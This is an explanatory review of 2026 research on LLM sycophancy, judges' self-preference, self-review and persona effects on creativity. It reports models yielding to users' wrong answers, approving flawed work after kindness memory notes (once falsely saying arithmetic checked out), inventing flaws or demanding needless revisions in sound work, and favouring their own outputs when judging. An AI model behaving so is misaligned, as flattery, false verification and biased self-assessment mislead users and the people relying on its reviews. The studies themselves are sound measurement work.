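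The short assertion made models abandon 75.7% of their correct answers and 92.9% of their wrong ones. In the side-by-side comparison, they abandoned about 31% of their correct answers and 56% of their wrong ones. These averages correspond to a d' of about 0.8 for the assertion and 0.6 for the comparison. The assertion therefore made models much more willing to switch than the comparison did, but not noticeably worse at telling when they should.

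Models may adopt a user's wrong answer because they treat it as evidence and give it too much weight, rather than because they want to please the user. This would explain two results from *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026), which tested four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5, on factual questions after the user had suggested a wrong answer. The suggestion had about the same effect whether the model expected the user or only an independent grader to see its reply. The models also followed wrong suggestions from apparently reliable sources more often than those from the user.

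That explanation fits factual questions better than it fits feedback on a text. A user who says "I think the answer is C" gives the model some evidence about the answer, but almost no evidence about whether an argument is sound by saying "I wrote this". In both versions, the experimenters also told the models that their score depended only on being correct, which may have removed any incentive to flatter.

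### Notes from earlier conversations

Many AI products now keep notes about a user from one conversation to the next. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) tested whether a request for kindness in one conversation would affect a review in another. This study did use texts that the user claimed to have written, but it mostly measured verdicts rather than tone. The main tests used five Claude models, from Sonnet 4.6 to Fable 5.

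In the first conversation, some users described a painful event, such as failing an exam, and asked for kindness. Others complained that people had reassured them when they needed correction. The model then wrote itself a note about the user. A second conversation began with this note and a request for feedback on unrelated work. The request included a sentence such as "I wrote the solution". The control condition used the same request without a note.

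The notes about kindness made the models more likely to approve flawed work. Sonnet 4.6 missed the error in 29.3% of incorrect mathematical solutions, up from 22.0%, and failed to identify the fallacy in 26.2% of flawed arguments, up from 21.0%. The change was larger for poems, where the model had to choose between the user's poem and a better one by someone else. Sonnet 4.6 chose the user's weaker poem 55% of the time, up from 21%, and Sonnet 5 did so 84% of the time, up from 52.5%.

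One user had failed an exam and mentioned that criticism of the bicycle they were repairing would be too much to bear. In a later conversation, they asked Opus 4.7 about a probability problem in which they had reduced 66/1326 to 12/221 instead of 11/221. Without a note, the model missed the error in 2 of 10 replies. With notes about kindness, it missed the error in 9 of 10, and in one reply it falsely said that the arithmetic checked out.

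Notes about rigor had an even larger effect in the opposite direction. The models read 40 arguments that two LLM judges had confirmed were free of fallacies. Without a note, they claimed to find flaws in at most 4% of them. With a note, the rate was 64.5% for Sonnet 5, 60.5% for Opus 4.7, 53.9% for Fable 5 and 45.8% for Opus 4.8. For example, Opus 4.7 praised a business argument for avoiding a false choice without the note, but said it attacked a straw man with the note.

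The users in this group had asked for strict feedback, so it was reasonable for the model to review their work more strictly, but not to invent flaws. The main results for kindness notes came from flawed work and those for rigor notes came mostly from sound work, so they can't show whether either note changed d', the model's ability to tell flawed work from sound work. A model with a rigor note might also have caught more real errors.

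The effects were weaker on full mathematical proofs, which the models graded in four categories from incorrect to correct. Rigor notes lowered the grades of strong proofs in all five models, but by no more than about a fifth of a category. Kindness notes raised the grades of flawed proofs in only two of the models. GPT-5.6, the one model from another company, shifted in favor of users' weaker poems, from 65% to 93%, but rigor notes had only slight effects on it.

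The user claimed authorship both with and without the notes, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of that claim. The conversations were scripted, and the software always loaded the note, even when it was irrelevant to the request. The study shows that a preference can spread from one setting to another, but not how often this happens to real users.

### When models rarely flatter

In a structured review, excessive criticism may be a bigger problem than flattery. For *Beyond Sycophancy*, Furtmann and Gerard (2026) wrote ten descriptions of clinical research methods, each with one major flaw, and a corrected version of each. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed them under seven framings and three stated levels of user expertise, producing 4,200 responses.

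The models endorsed a flawed description in only 3 of 2,100 responses. But Anthropic's models recommended major revision of the corrected descriptions in 14.5% of responses, and OpenAI's did so in 48.8%. Users who sounded confident did not get more approval. If anything, the odds that a model demanded unnecessary revision were higher for them (odds ratio 2.74), although the uncertainty range was wide (1.05 to 7.14) and framing had no significant effect overall.

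These results don't contradict the evidence of leniency in ordinary conversation, because each request was for a structured review, which makes the task clear and leaves less room for polite evasion. The low endorsement rate doesn't show that the models identified the flaws, since they also demanded major revision of many sound descriptions. The experiment used only ten pairs of descriptions, so it may not represent other kinds of work. It does show that telling models to be less agreeable would be the wrong remedy in some settings.

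It is also uncertain how much flattery harms a piece of writing. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people revised their drafts after feedback from one of four AI personas. On a scale from 0 to 5, their writing improved by 0.24 points with the most sycophantic persona and 0.34 with the objective one. The final drafts did not differ significantly between personas after adjustment for the task and the quality of the first draft, but the results were too uncertain to rule out a small effect. A writer who is told that a weak draft is excellent could still make a poor decision about whether to publish it.

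### Do the usual remedies work?

One popular remedy is to tell the model that someone else wrote the text. The software engineer Sean Goedecke recommends this in *When you should lie to the language model*, based on his experience with GPT-4o and o3, which newer models have since replaced. When he asked for blunt criticism, he got just enough to satisfy the request, but when he said he was reviewing a blog post for somebody else, the whole reply was detailed criticism.

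His prompt also told the model to be as critical as necessary, named typos and the flow of the argument as things to check, and asked for a list of suggestions. Any of these could have produced more criticism. Sharma and colleagues tested the claim about authorship on its own, with the cue "I did not write this", but they compared only how positive the comments were. None of these experiments shows that telling a model the user didn't write a text helps it find more real flaws without also reporting more false ones.

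Changing only the grammatical person seems to be a weak version of this remedy. When Dubois and colleagues had models rewrite "I believe" as "the user believes" before answering, sycophancy fell only slightly, from 1.42 to 1.19 on their statistical scale, where lower is better. Telling the model not to be sycophantic brought it down to 0.73. Telling the model that a colleague wrote the text removes the user's personal stake without suggesting that the user dislikes the work. Passing the text off as the model's own could introduce a different bias.

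Asking a model to be blunt can make it too critical. The notes about rigor in Liang and colleagues' experiment, which resemble such a request, led most of the models to find flaws in about half or more of the sound arguments. In *DialDefer*, Rabbani and colleagues gave Qwen 2.5 7B a milder instruction to be honest. This lowered its average deference score from 33.8 to 10.4, but made it too skeptical of speakers on three of the nine benchmarks. Average accuracy went from 59.2% to 58.8%, so the instruction changed how readily the model agreed but did not improve its judgment.

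Prompts that warn against sycophancy have a similar drawback. Shapira and colleagues found that these prompts made models less likely to adopt a user's suggestion, but also less likely to accept one from a reliable source. Across the frontier models, the two reductions were closely correlated (0.87). Half of the suggestions were correct answers to questions that the model had initially got wrong, so some of this resistance was harmful. A reviewing model that is told to maintain its objections may also ignore a valid explanation of why one is mistaken.

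In Dubois and colleagues' experiment, turning a statement into a question reduced sycophancy more than a warning did. The sycophancy estimate for statements was 1.13 without a remedy, 0.51 with a warning, 0.16 when the model rewrote the statement as a question before answering, and −0.55 when a separate model did the rewriting. The plain-language summary of the UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell* advises users to ask "Is X true?" instead of stating that they believe it. According to the summary, the researchers haven't tested the method on questions with correct answers or in longer conversations.

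This suggests that when asking for feedback on a draft, a user could replace "I think my argument is convincing" with a question that names a part of the argument and what to check in it. That also removes the hint about the answer the user wants.

When a user disputes a model's review, Kim and Khashabi recommend starting a new session and asking the model to compare the two positions side by side. In their experiment, this gave the largest net gain in correct answers, 24.6 percentage points compared with 17.1 for the short assertion. It is better to label the positions neutrally, since the model may otherwise favor the one that appears to be the user's.

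People who want both encouragement and accurate criticism could ask the model to report every serious problem it finds and explain each one kindly. The empathetic disagreements in Li and colleagues' study suggest that models can do this, but researchers would still need to test the prompt on texts with known flaws and on sound ones.

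## Is a model kinder to text it wrote itself?

People and automated systems often ask a model to check an answer it has just written. If the model is too lenient with its own work, it may approve errors it would catch in someone else's.

A model might be lenient toward its own text for three reasons. It might prefer the text's style or reasoning, even if nothing in the prompt reveals who wrote it. A label such as "you wrote this" might raise its rating of any text. Or the conversation in which it wrote the text might influence the review, because its earlier reasoning is still in the prompt. Researchers use "self-preference" for any tendency to favor its own output. "Self-attribution bias" is the narrower tendency to rate a text higher because it is presented as the model's own.

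A strong model may rate its own text highly because the text is good, so a high rating alone doesn't show bias. To test for bias, researchers compare the model's rating with other judges' ratings of the same text, or keep the text the same and change only how they present it.

### Preference without a label

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 clinical questions from practicing US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, without seeing who wrote them. The main measure compares two rankings of the same answer:

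Answer rank bias = average place from the seven other models − place from the model that wrote it

The average places below follow from the published biases and win rates, with 1 as the best place and 8 as the worst.

| Model | Place it gave its own answers | Place the others gave them | Answer rank bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 |
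| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by an average of 1.22 places. These self-rankings can't all be right, because the places of eight answers must add up to 36, and the places the models gave their own answers add up to only about 27. Claude Opus 5's bias looks moderate because the other models ranked its answers second on average, so it could raise them by only one place.

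Comparing scores instead of ranks can hide a model's bias toward its own text. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower (out of 5) than the other judges did, yet ranked them above 93.7% of the competing answers. It probably scored harshly in general.

On 200 of the questions, the bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places, when the judges were shown which model had written each answer. The cause therefore seems to be something in the answers themselves, such as their style, formatting or reasoning. A model may also apply the same standards when it writes and when it judges. For example, a model that favors thoroughness will tend to write thorough answers and rank them highly, even if it doesn't recognize them as its own.

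Length doesn't explain the result well. Answers twice as long did rank 1.31 places higher. But the self-preference measure compares how different judges ranked the same answer, so length is the same for each judge. Models also showed less self-preference on their unusually long answers.

The bias was about half as large in 200 simulated consultations, at 0.53 to 0.62 places in the ranking. Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so the study can't show which rankings were medically sound.

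Models may also prefer text written by any AI model to text written by people. Ansari and colleagues cite a study by Alvarez-Arenas and others in which LLM judges favored AI-written clinical answers over human ones, apparently because of the AI answers' length and language.

### Labels without a writing style

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, August 2026) removed writing style from the comparison by having models judge selections of story elements instead of prose. Ten models were given a list of 200 one-sentence elements, covering events, characters, settings and style. Each model picked 20 that would work well together in a story, and did this 30 times. The selections still differed by model, and a simple classifier could identify the source 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

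In the blind part of the experiment, every model scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on four qualities, such as originality and coherence. Seven of the ten models scored their own selections higher on average than other models' selections. The difference was statistically significant for Kimi K2.6 (1.09 points), GPT-5.5 (0.86) and Claude Opus 4.7 (0.51). Two models scored other models' selections significantly higher than their own, Grok 4.3 by 0.67 points and Qwen3.6-35B by 0.90.

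Some of these differences reflected quality. Kimi's selections, for example, got high scores from nearly every judge. After the team adjusted for the quality of the selections and how harshly each judge scored, an average self-preference of 0.18 points remained. It fell to almost zero when they excluded Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which gave nearly everything similar scores. Such a judge can seem to favor itself just because it doesn't mark down its own weak work.

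The team also kept all ten judges and allowed each a different bias. The average bias was then no longer significant, but its uncertainty range ran from −0.08 to 0.44, and the judges varied widely. The blind results therefore show no consistent self-preference across models, though some models may have favored their own selections.

For the labeled part, the team paired the judge's selections with selections by other models that the judge had scored about equally when blind. In the prompt, they labeled each one as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model". Each selection appeared under each label, so half of the labels were false.

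Selections labeled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher than those labeled as another model's. The true source made almost no difference. When the label said the selection was the judge's own, the average was 4.92 for selections that really were and 4.91 for those that weren't. When the label said it was another model's, the averages were 4.50 for the judge's own selections and 4.48 for the others. The table shows how each label changed the scores compared with the blind test.

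| Judge | Self-label | Other-label | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 | Symmetric |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.18 | −0.44 | Symmetric |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.15 | −0.39 | Symmetric |
| Qwen3.6-35B | +0.13 | −0.52 | Symmetric |
| Grok 4.3 | +0.13 | −0.20 | Symmetric |
| Mistral Large 3 | +0.08 | −0.27 | Symmetric |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 (not significant) | Raises its own |
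| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 (not significant) | Raises its own |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.34 | Lowers others' |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 | Lowers both |

Averaged over the ten judges, the self-label added 0.15 points and the other-label subtracted 0.28. About two-thirds of the gap therefore came from lower scores for work labeled as another model's. This split is less certain than the gap itself because the labeled prompt, unlike the blind prompt, also described the selection as the most useful elements for writing a story.

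The labels also affected ratings of research proposals. On a 10-point scale, the self-label raised the overall score by 0.20 and the novelty score by 0.24 but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12. Neither test had an answer key, so it isn't clear which label led to more accurate scores.

Chae and colleagues found that labels had a clear effect, but naming the models in the medical study had almost none. One possible reason is that the medical study's prompts used names such as "GPT-5.6 Sol" instead of "your own". A model may not recognize the name as its own, and a name also carries a reputation. The medical judges also saw eight full answers side by side, which gave them much more information than a label.

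### The conversation in which the text was written

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models generally judged the same work more leniently when it appeared in their own earlier turn than when a user supplied it. Simply telling the models that they had written the work had little effect.

This suggests that a model should review its work in a new session. Song (2026) tested that advice in *Cross-Context Review*, using 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts in Korean. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them, and each contained five planted errors. The same model then reviewed them under four conditions. The results below come from the corrected version of the paper. F1 combines precision and recall, and is high only when both are high.

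| Review | What the reviewer saw | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The text only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| One self-review | The whole conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with request | The text and the original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Second self-review | The conversation and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

The first version of the paper reported that a fresh session was significantly better than all three alternatives. While reusing the records, Song found that in one of the three runs of the single self-review, 92% of the error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. Nobody could therefore confirm that the model had produced those descriptions.

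Excluding that run raised the F1 of a single self-review from 24.5% to 27.1%, and the advantage of a fresh session was no longer significant (p = 0.26). The first version also stated that a fresh session ranked first in every run, but that was true only of the first run. The records of the other runs also lack the model's raw output, so those runs are unverified.

A fresh session still did significantly better than a second self-review (p = 0.004). Even this comparison has a confound, because the model wrote its fresh reviews in English and its self-reviews in Korean. English may have helped the model reason, but the scoring software matched keywords against a Korean answer key, which may have lowered the English reviews' scores.

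Song concludes that a second review is better done in a fresh session. That is reasonable, but the experiment didn't measure how many errors a self-review and a fresh review find together. Song also planted the errors after the model had written the texts. A model might defend mistakes it made itself more strongly, since its reasoning for them would still be in the conversation.

### Self-review and a reviewer from another family

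Self-review can fail in ways other than leniency. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) had the small model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solve 100 olympiad mathematics problems, and it got 52 right. Either Gemini itself or gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, then accepted or rejected each solution, and Gemini revised the rejected ones once. The reviewer saw only the problem and the end of the solution, so the experiment compared the two reviewers without the influence of an earlier conversation.

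The values of d' and c in the table include the usual correction for small counts.

| Result | Self-review | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 41 of 48 (85%) | 27 of 48 (56%) |
| Correct answers rejected | 18 of 52 (35%) | 1 of 52 (2%) |
| Total rejections | 59 | 28 |
| Wrong answers repaired | 9 | 12 |
| Correct answers spoiled | 3 | 0 |
| Final accuracy | 58% | 64% |
| d' | 1.41 | 2.06 |
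| c | −0.32 | 0.88 |

Self-review caught the most errors, but its 59 rejections led to 9 repairs, or 6.6 rejections per repair. Of the other 50 rejections, 23 replaced one wrong answer with another, 9 left a wrong answer unchanged, 15 left a correct answer unchanged and 3 made a correct answer wrong. With gpt-oss-20b, 28 rejections led to 12 repairs, or 2.3 per repair. Of the other 16 rejections, 12 replaced one wrong answer with another and 4 left the answer unchanged.

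Accuracy rose by 12 percentage points with gpt-oss-20b as the reviewer, a statistically significant gain, and by 6 points with self-review, which was not significant. The two reviewers' final accuracies did not differ significantly (p = 0.238), so the study doesn't establish that either reviewer leads to better final answers than the other.

Self-review would have done more damage if Gemini had acted on its own criticism more often. In one case, it rejected the correct answer, 17, with a faulty argument about circles through sets of points, and then changed the answer to 7. But it kept 15 of the 18 correct answers that it rejected. If it had replaced all 18 with wrong answers, its final accuracy would have been 43%, compared with 52% without review.

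Gemini was therefore too harsh on its own solutions, much as some models reject correct code when asked to explain and fix it. The reviewers differ most clearly in c, their readiness to object. The higher d' of gpt-oss-20b suggests that it also has better judgment, but that value depends heavily on a single false rejection. It also accepted more solutions partly because a usage limit cut off 16 of its reviews, which the software counted as acceptances.

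gpt-oss-20b may be better at these problems, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a different model family from that of a more capable reviewer. Being from another family is not enough, since a third reviewer, Llama-3.1-8B, rejected only two solutions, and neither rejection changed the answer. Llama-3.1-8B could solve almost none of the problems itself.

### What each remedy changes

Removing the label prevents the judge from raising or lowering its scores based on who it is told wrote the text. Giving no source is better than replacing "you wrote this" with "another AI wrote this", which made most of the judges in Chae and colleagues' experiment harsher. All eight medical judges favored their own answers even without any names, so removing the label does not remove a model's preference for its own style.

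A fresh session removes the label and the conversation, including the model's earlier reasoning and any claims that the work is correct. Starting one takes little effort, but the reviewer still has the same preferences and gaps in knowledge as the writer. The new session also lacks the user's requirements. The user can add them to the new prompt, although in Song's experiment, fresh reviews that included the original request did no better than those without it.

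Only a different model can address a preference for the writer's own style or a mistake the writer would repeat. A model from another company is probably the safer choice, because two models from the same company may share habits. The medical study couldn't test this, since its figure for each company's models included each model's ratings of its own answers. The new reviewer also has its own level of strictness, so it's worth checking how often it objects to sound work. In Tanveer's experiment, review by gpt-oss-20b used more tokens per problem than self-review, but about the same number per additional correct answer (roughly 24,000, compared with 26,000 for self-review).

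## Do creative roles make a model's ideas and writing more original?

A role might matter more for generating ideas than for criticism, because researchers can check criticism against known flaws, but a request for new ideas has no single right answer. Expert personas had mixed effects on writing scores in Hu and colleagues' tests. Many users instead give the model a creative role, such as a brilliant inventor or a prize-winning novelist.

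Originality is how unusual an idea is, and usefulness (or utility) is how well it would work. Psychologists often test both with the alternative uses task, in which people list unusual uses for an everyday object. For a plastic bottle, "carry water" is useful but not original. "Cut off the base and cover a seedling with the top" is less common and still works, while "fly it to the moon" is original but useless.

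Diversity is a property of a whole set of ideas. Suppose 100 people each ask a chatbot for one use for a bottle, and it tells all of them to cover a seedling with it. Each person has a decent idea, but the set has no diversity. A creative role could improve every answer and still give all 100 people the same one.

To measure these qualities automatically, researchers often convert each idea into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar ideas end up close together. Common definitions are

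Originality = average distance from each idea to the nearest common use

Diversity = average distance between all pairs of ideas in the set

Wording can distort similarity scores. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026), two people both suggested eating more fruit, but their ideas had a similarity of only 0.37 because they phrased them differently. A model's ideas for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope had a similarity of 0.71, largely because both mentioned sensors and an app. Sorting ideas into categories and counting the categories avoids much of this problem.

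### Ten prompts and a plastic bottle

In December 2025, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues asked 12 models for original uses of a plastic bottle (*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, 2026). They wrote ten prompts and ran each 100 times on every model. One prompt began "You are the most creative person on the planet". Another had no role but told the model to think across fields such as art, survival and science fiction, and to be bold and weird. An automated scorer rated each idea's originality from 1 to 5, and each answer's score was the average of its ideas' ratings.

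By repeating the runs, the team could work out how much of the variation in the results came from the model, the prompt, particular combinations of the two, and chance differences between identical runs.

| Source of variation | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Combination of model and prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Chance | 10.6% | 33.7% |

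These shares depend on which prompts and models the team chose. Some prompts barely differed in their effects. For example, adding spelling mistakes changed average originality only from 3.49 to 3.48. If the team had used ten prompts that differed this little, the prompt's share would have been close to zero.

The next table compares the creative role and the prompt about different fields with the plain request. It shows six of the models and the average for all 12.

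| Model | Originality: plain / role / fields | Ideas per answer: plain / role / fields |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 | 3.52 / 4.39 / 4.11 | 22 / 10 / 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.50 / 4.26 / 4.01 | 45 / 15 / 59 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.62 / 4.25 / 4.06 | 216 / 55 / 131 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.03 / 4.34 / 4.24 | 13 / 10 / 16 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.39 / 3.51 / 3.65 | 19 / 14 / 28 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 3.39 / 3.50 / 3.82 | 66 / 19 / 48 |
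| Average of all 12 | 3.49 / 3.89 / 3.88 | 58 / 20 / 55 |

The creative role raised originality in every model, but by very different amounts. On average, it did no better than the prompt about fields, which it beat in six models and trailed in the other six.

It also cut the average number of ideas by almost two-thirds. Prompts account for only 4.2% of the variation in the number of ideas, so Haase and colleagues call their effect on quantity negligible. But that share is small mainly because the models differ so much and most of the prompts left the number of ideas about the same.

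The gain in originality is harder to interpret because the lists were also shorter. If the role led a model to leave out its least original ideas, the average would rise even if the remaining ideas were no more original than before. The results from the prompt about fields are stronger evidence of more original ideas, at least in Claude, where both the number of ideas and their average originality rose.

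Haase and colleagues also looked at exceptional answers, the 1% with the highest average originality (4.36 or more). Grok produced 66 of them, 5.5 times its expected share, and Gemini produced 35. Grok's average with the creative role was 4.39, so its typical answer in that role counted as exceptional. When prompted to think step by step, Grok ranked 11th of the 12 models.

An answer counts as exceptional here if its ideas have a high average score, so it may not contain the best single idea. GPT-5.1's 216 ideas from the plain request could include one better than any of the 55 it listed in the creative role. The scorer also tended to give longer ideas higher scores. Adjusting for length left the ranking of models mostly unchanged, but that doesn't show how much of the creative role's gain would remain. Nobody rated whether the ideas were useful.

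### Famous founders and ordinary people

Deng, Brucks and Toubia studied the variety of ideas across many separate chats. They had GPT-4o, an older model, propose ten fitness products in each of 99 sessions, one product at a time. The model had no persona in one condition. In another, each session used a different creative persona, such as the founder of Lululemon or a co-founder of Peloton. In a third, the personas were ordinary people drawn at random from a large collection, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding. They also recruited 121 people to do the same task and kept the 99 who spent little time away from the survey page.

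GPT-4o then labeled each product, including those from people, with one of 9 fitness goals, one of 9 psychological needs and one of 10 physical forms, which allows 810 combinations. The table shows how many different combinations appeared in each condition, including repeats of the experiment with two newer models. The 99 people's products covered 208 combinations.

| Condition | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol |
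|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 89 | 63 | 68 |
| Creative personas | 164 | 196 | 172 |
| Ordinary personas | 208 | 215 | 198 |
| Ordinary personas, with revision | 264 | 274 | 263 |

Creative personas produced much more variety than no persona, but ordinary personas produced the most. The gap between ordinary and creative personas was smaller in the newer models. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it was not statistically significant on this count (p = 0.07), and creative personas scored slightly higher on another measure, the average number of labels on which two ideas differed.

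Deng and colleagues explain the results with two ideas from research on human creativity. The first is knowledge partitioning, which means that each person knows only a small part of what humanity knows, so different people start from different places. A birdwatcher, for example, might suggest a hiking app that follows migration routes. A language model learns from the writing of millions of people but blends it together, so separate chats tend to start from the same popular ideas. On this account, a persona moves the model's starting point to less popular ideas.

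The other is fixation, the tendency of early ideas to limit later ones. A model writes each new idea with its previous ones still in the prompt, so a first product with a progress tracker can lead to nine more with trackers. A persona also stays in the prompt and might make this worse by keeping the model's ideas in one area.

To measure how much the starting points varied, the team counted the different labels among the first ideas of ten randomly chosen sessions. People averaged 14.3 labels. GPT-4o averaged 8.7 without a persona, 12.3 with creative personas and 14.1 with ordinary ones. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged only 4.2 without a persona. Ten identical products would have three labels, so nearly all its sessions began with the same kind of product. With either creative or ordinary personas, it averaged about 13.

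To measure fixation, the team counted how many new labels each further idea added within a session. People and GPT-4o without a persona both added about 1.02 per idea. Ordinary personas lowered GPT-4o's figure to 0.88, while creative personas had no clear effect (0.99). In GPT-5.6 Sol, both kinds of persona lowered it by about the same amount, from 0.99 to 0.82.

The revision procedure was meant to counter fixation. The model first wrote ten short titles, then revised them to be bolder and more different from one another, and only then wrote full descriptions. With ordinary personas, this raised GPT-4o's rate from 0.88 to 1.07, while people's rate stayed about the same. However, the model also wrote all ten ideas at once in this condition. When it wrote them one at a time, still with ordinary personas, the procedure raised its rate by less.

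The comparison between creative and ordinary personas is flawed because nearly all the creative ones came from fitness and wellness, while the ordinary ones came from every field. One of the ordinary personas was also an award-winning chemist who had revolutionized the ink industry. The ordinary personas may therefore have done better because their backgrounds were more varied, not because they were ordinary. A fairer test would compare inventors with ordinary people from an equally wide range of fields.

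The experiment also doesn't show what happens when everyone uses the same creative role, because each session had a different persona. Deng and colleagues measured only variety, so some of the extra combinations may have been poor products.

### Originality at the expense of usefulness

Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Homogeneity*, also measured usefulness. They had the open model Gemma-4-31B suggest uses for seven objects with no persona, with five random personas, or with five "evolved" ones. They created the evolved personas by having a model repeatedly rewrite persona descriptions, keeping those whose embeddings were far from all the others, and then picking the five that were furthest apart. They did not use the alternative uses task to create or select these personas.

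Evolved personas raised the ideas' average distance from common uses by 26% compared with no persona, and raised a measure of how spread out the ideas were by 79%. When people sorted the uses into categories, the number of categories per valid use rose from 0.29 to 0.43, or from roughly 7 kinds of use per object without a persona to 11 with evolved ones.

A judge model, Qwen3.6-27B, then scored the uses from 1 to 5. The "creativity prompt" in the table defined a creative use.

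| Prompt | Originality | Utility | Overall creativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common uses | 1.68 | 4.86 | 2.02 |
| Alternative uses, no persona | 2.63 | 4.30 | 2.72 |
| Alternative uses, random personas | 2.78 | 4.28 | 2.96 |
| Alternative uses, evolved personas | 2.97 | 4.08 | 3.10 |
| Creativity prompt, no persona | 3.17 | 3.38 | 3.19 |
| Creativity prompt, evolved personas | 3.31 | 3.38 | 3.39 |

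More original uses were generally less useful, which is partly unavoidable because common uses tend to be useful. Random personas raised originality with almost no loss of utility. The creativity prompt raised originality more than any set of personas, but it also lowered utility the most. Adding evolved personas to that prompt did not lower utility further. The judge's scores for originality and utility each correlated at about 0.6 with people's ratings, so small differences are uncertain.

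Quality fell more on five open-ended requests drawn from real user queries. The average quality score was 4.84 out of 5 without a persona, 4.43 with random personas and 3.48 with evolved ones, although the answers became more varied. Moon and colleagues describe the trade-offs of their method as minimal, which fits the results for household objects much better than these. The size of the loss is uncertain because the judge's quality scores agreed only weakly with human ratings.

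### Personas made of gibberish

Moon and colleagues also tested personas in which made-up words replaced the meaningful ones. These personas were as long as the real ones but described nobody, so comparing the two could show whether a persona's content matters. Gemma copied some of the made-up words into its answers, and the team deleted those words before measuring distances.

The gibberish personas scored higher than the evolved ones on the study's main distance measures. They scored 15.9 for distance from common uses, compared with 13.6 for evolved personas and 10.8 for no persona. For the spread of ideas, they scored 3.1, compared with 2.5 for evolved personas.

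In the gibberish condition, only 69% of the uses were valid, compared with about 98% with no persona or with evolved personas. Gibberish produced about 7 different kinds of use per object, no more than using no persona. For the three objects with separate creativity scores, gibberish averaged 2.37, compared with 2.78 for no persona and 3.11 for evolved personas.

A large distance between ideas is not enough to show creativity, since a confusing prompt can also produce it. Some of the distance gained with real personas may come from the unusual text in the prompt. The meaning of a persona still matters, because the evolved personas led to more kinds of valid use and higher creativity scores, while gibberish did not.

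Sets of personas that were further apart did not reliably produce more varied uses. Across 14 sets, the correlation between the distance separating the personas and the variety of uses was 0.40, with an uncertainty range from −0.19 to 0.78.

### Story plots from mixed personality profiles

Personas can also make story plots more varied. In *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (Wan and Kalman, 2025), a model wrote ten personality profiles, each combining traits drawn at random from 14 categories, including cultural background, thinking style and interests. GPT-4o then wrote 30 three-sentence plots as each persona, all about an adventure on another planet.

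On a similarity scale where 100 means identical, pairs of plots written with the same persona averaged 87.4, and pairs written with different personas averaged 82.9. Thirty plots from a generic prompt averaged 91.0, so they were more alike than plots written with a single persona.

The most distinctive persona was Carlos, a technology enthusiast from the Caribbean who loved comedy. His characters had to learn an alien language of balloon animals. The least distinctive was Elena, a North American interested in business and graphic novels. Each profile combined many traits, so the experiment can't show which mattered. Carlos's love of comedy probably worked much like an instruction to write a funny plot.

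The comparison with the generic prompt also doesn't isolate the effect of personas. The generic plots came from an older model, GPT-4, in 30 separate runs. Each persona's plots came from a single request for a list, so the model had its earlier plots in context and could avoid repeating them. The similarity scores don't measure whether the plots were good, and nonsense can score well on a distance measure, as the gibberish personas showed.

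Wan and Kalman then had 97 people write short stories with no AI plot idea, one, or up to five from the persona collection. Stories written with AI ideas were no more alike than those written without them. The average similarity of a story to the rest of its group was 90.6 without AI ideas, 90.1 with one and 90.2 with up to five. In an earlier experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, people who received AI plot ideas wrote more similar stories than people who received none.

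One analysis found that stories written with a single plot idea were more varied than those written without any (p = 0.019), but a more cautious analysis did not find a significant difference (p = 0.064). The study was too small to settle this. It also had no group that received generic plots, so the evidence that personas kept the stories from becoming alike depends on a comparison with a different experiment.

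### Ability, direction or randomness?

A creative role could add ability, direct the model to less common ideas, or just make its output more random.

Randomness explains little of the gain from creative personas. When Deng and colleagues raised GPT-4o's temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 without a persona, the number of combinations rose only from 89 to 97, compared with 164 with creative personas. At 2.0, the output was often garbled.

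The bottle experiment gave a similar result. Averaged over the 12 models, the standard deviation of originality between identical runs rose from about 0.08 with the plain request to 0.12 with the creative role. The average score rose by 0.40, several times either standard deviation. The small increase in spread may have come from the shorter lists, because the average score of 20 ideas varies more than the average score of 58.

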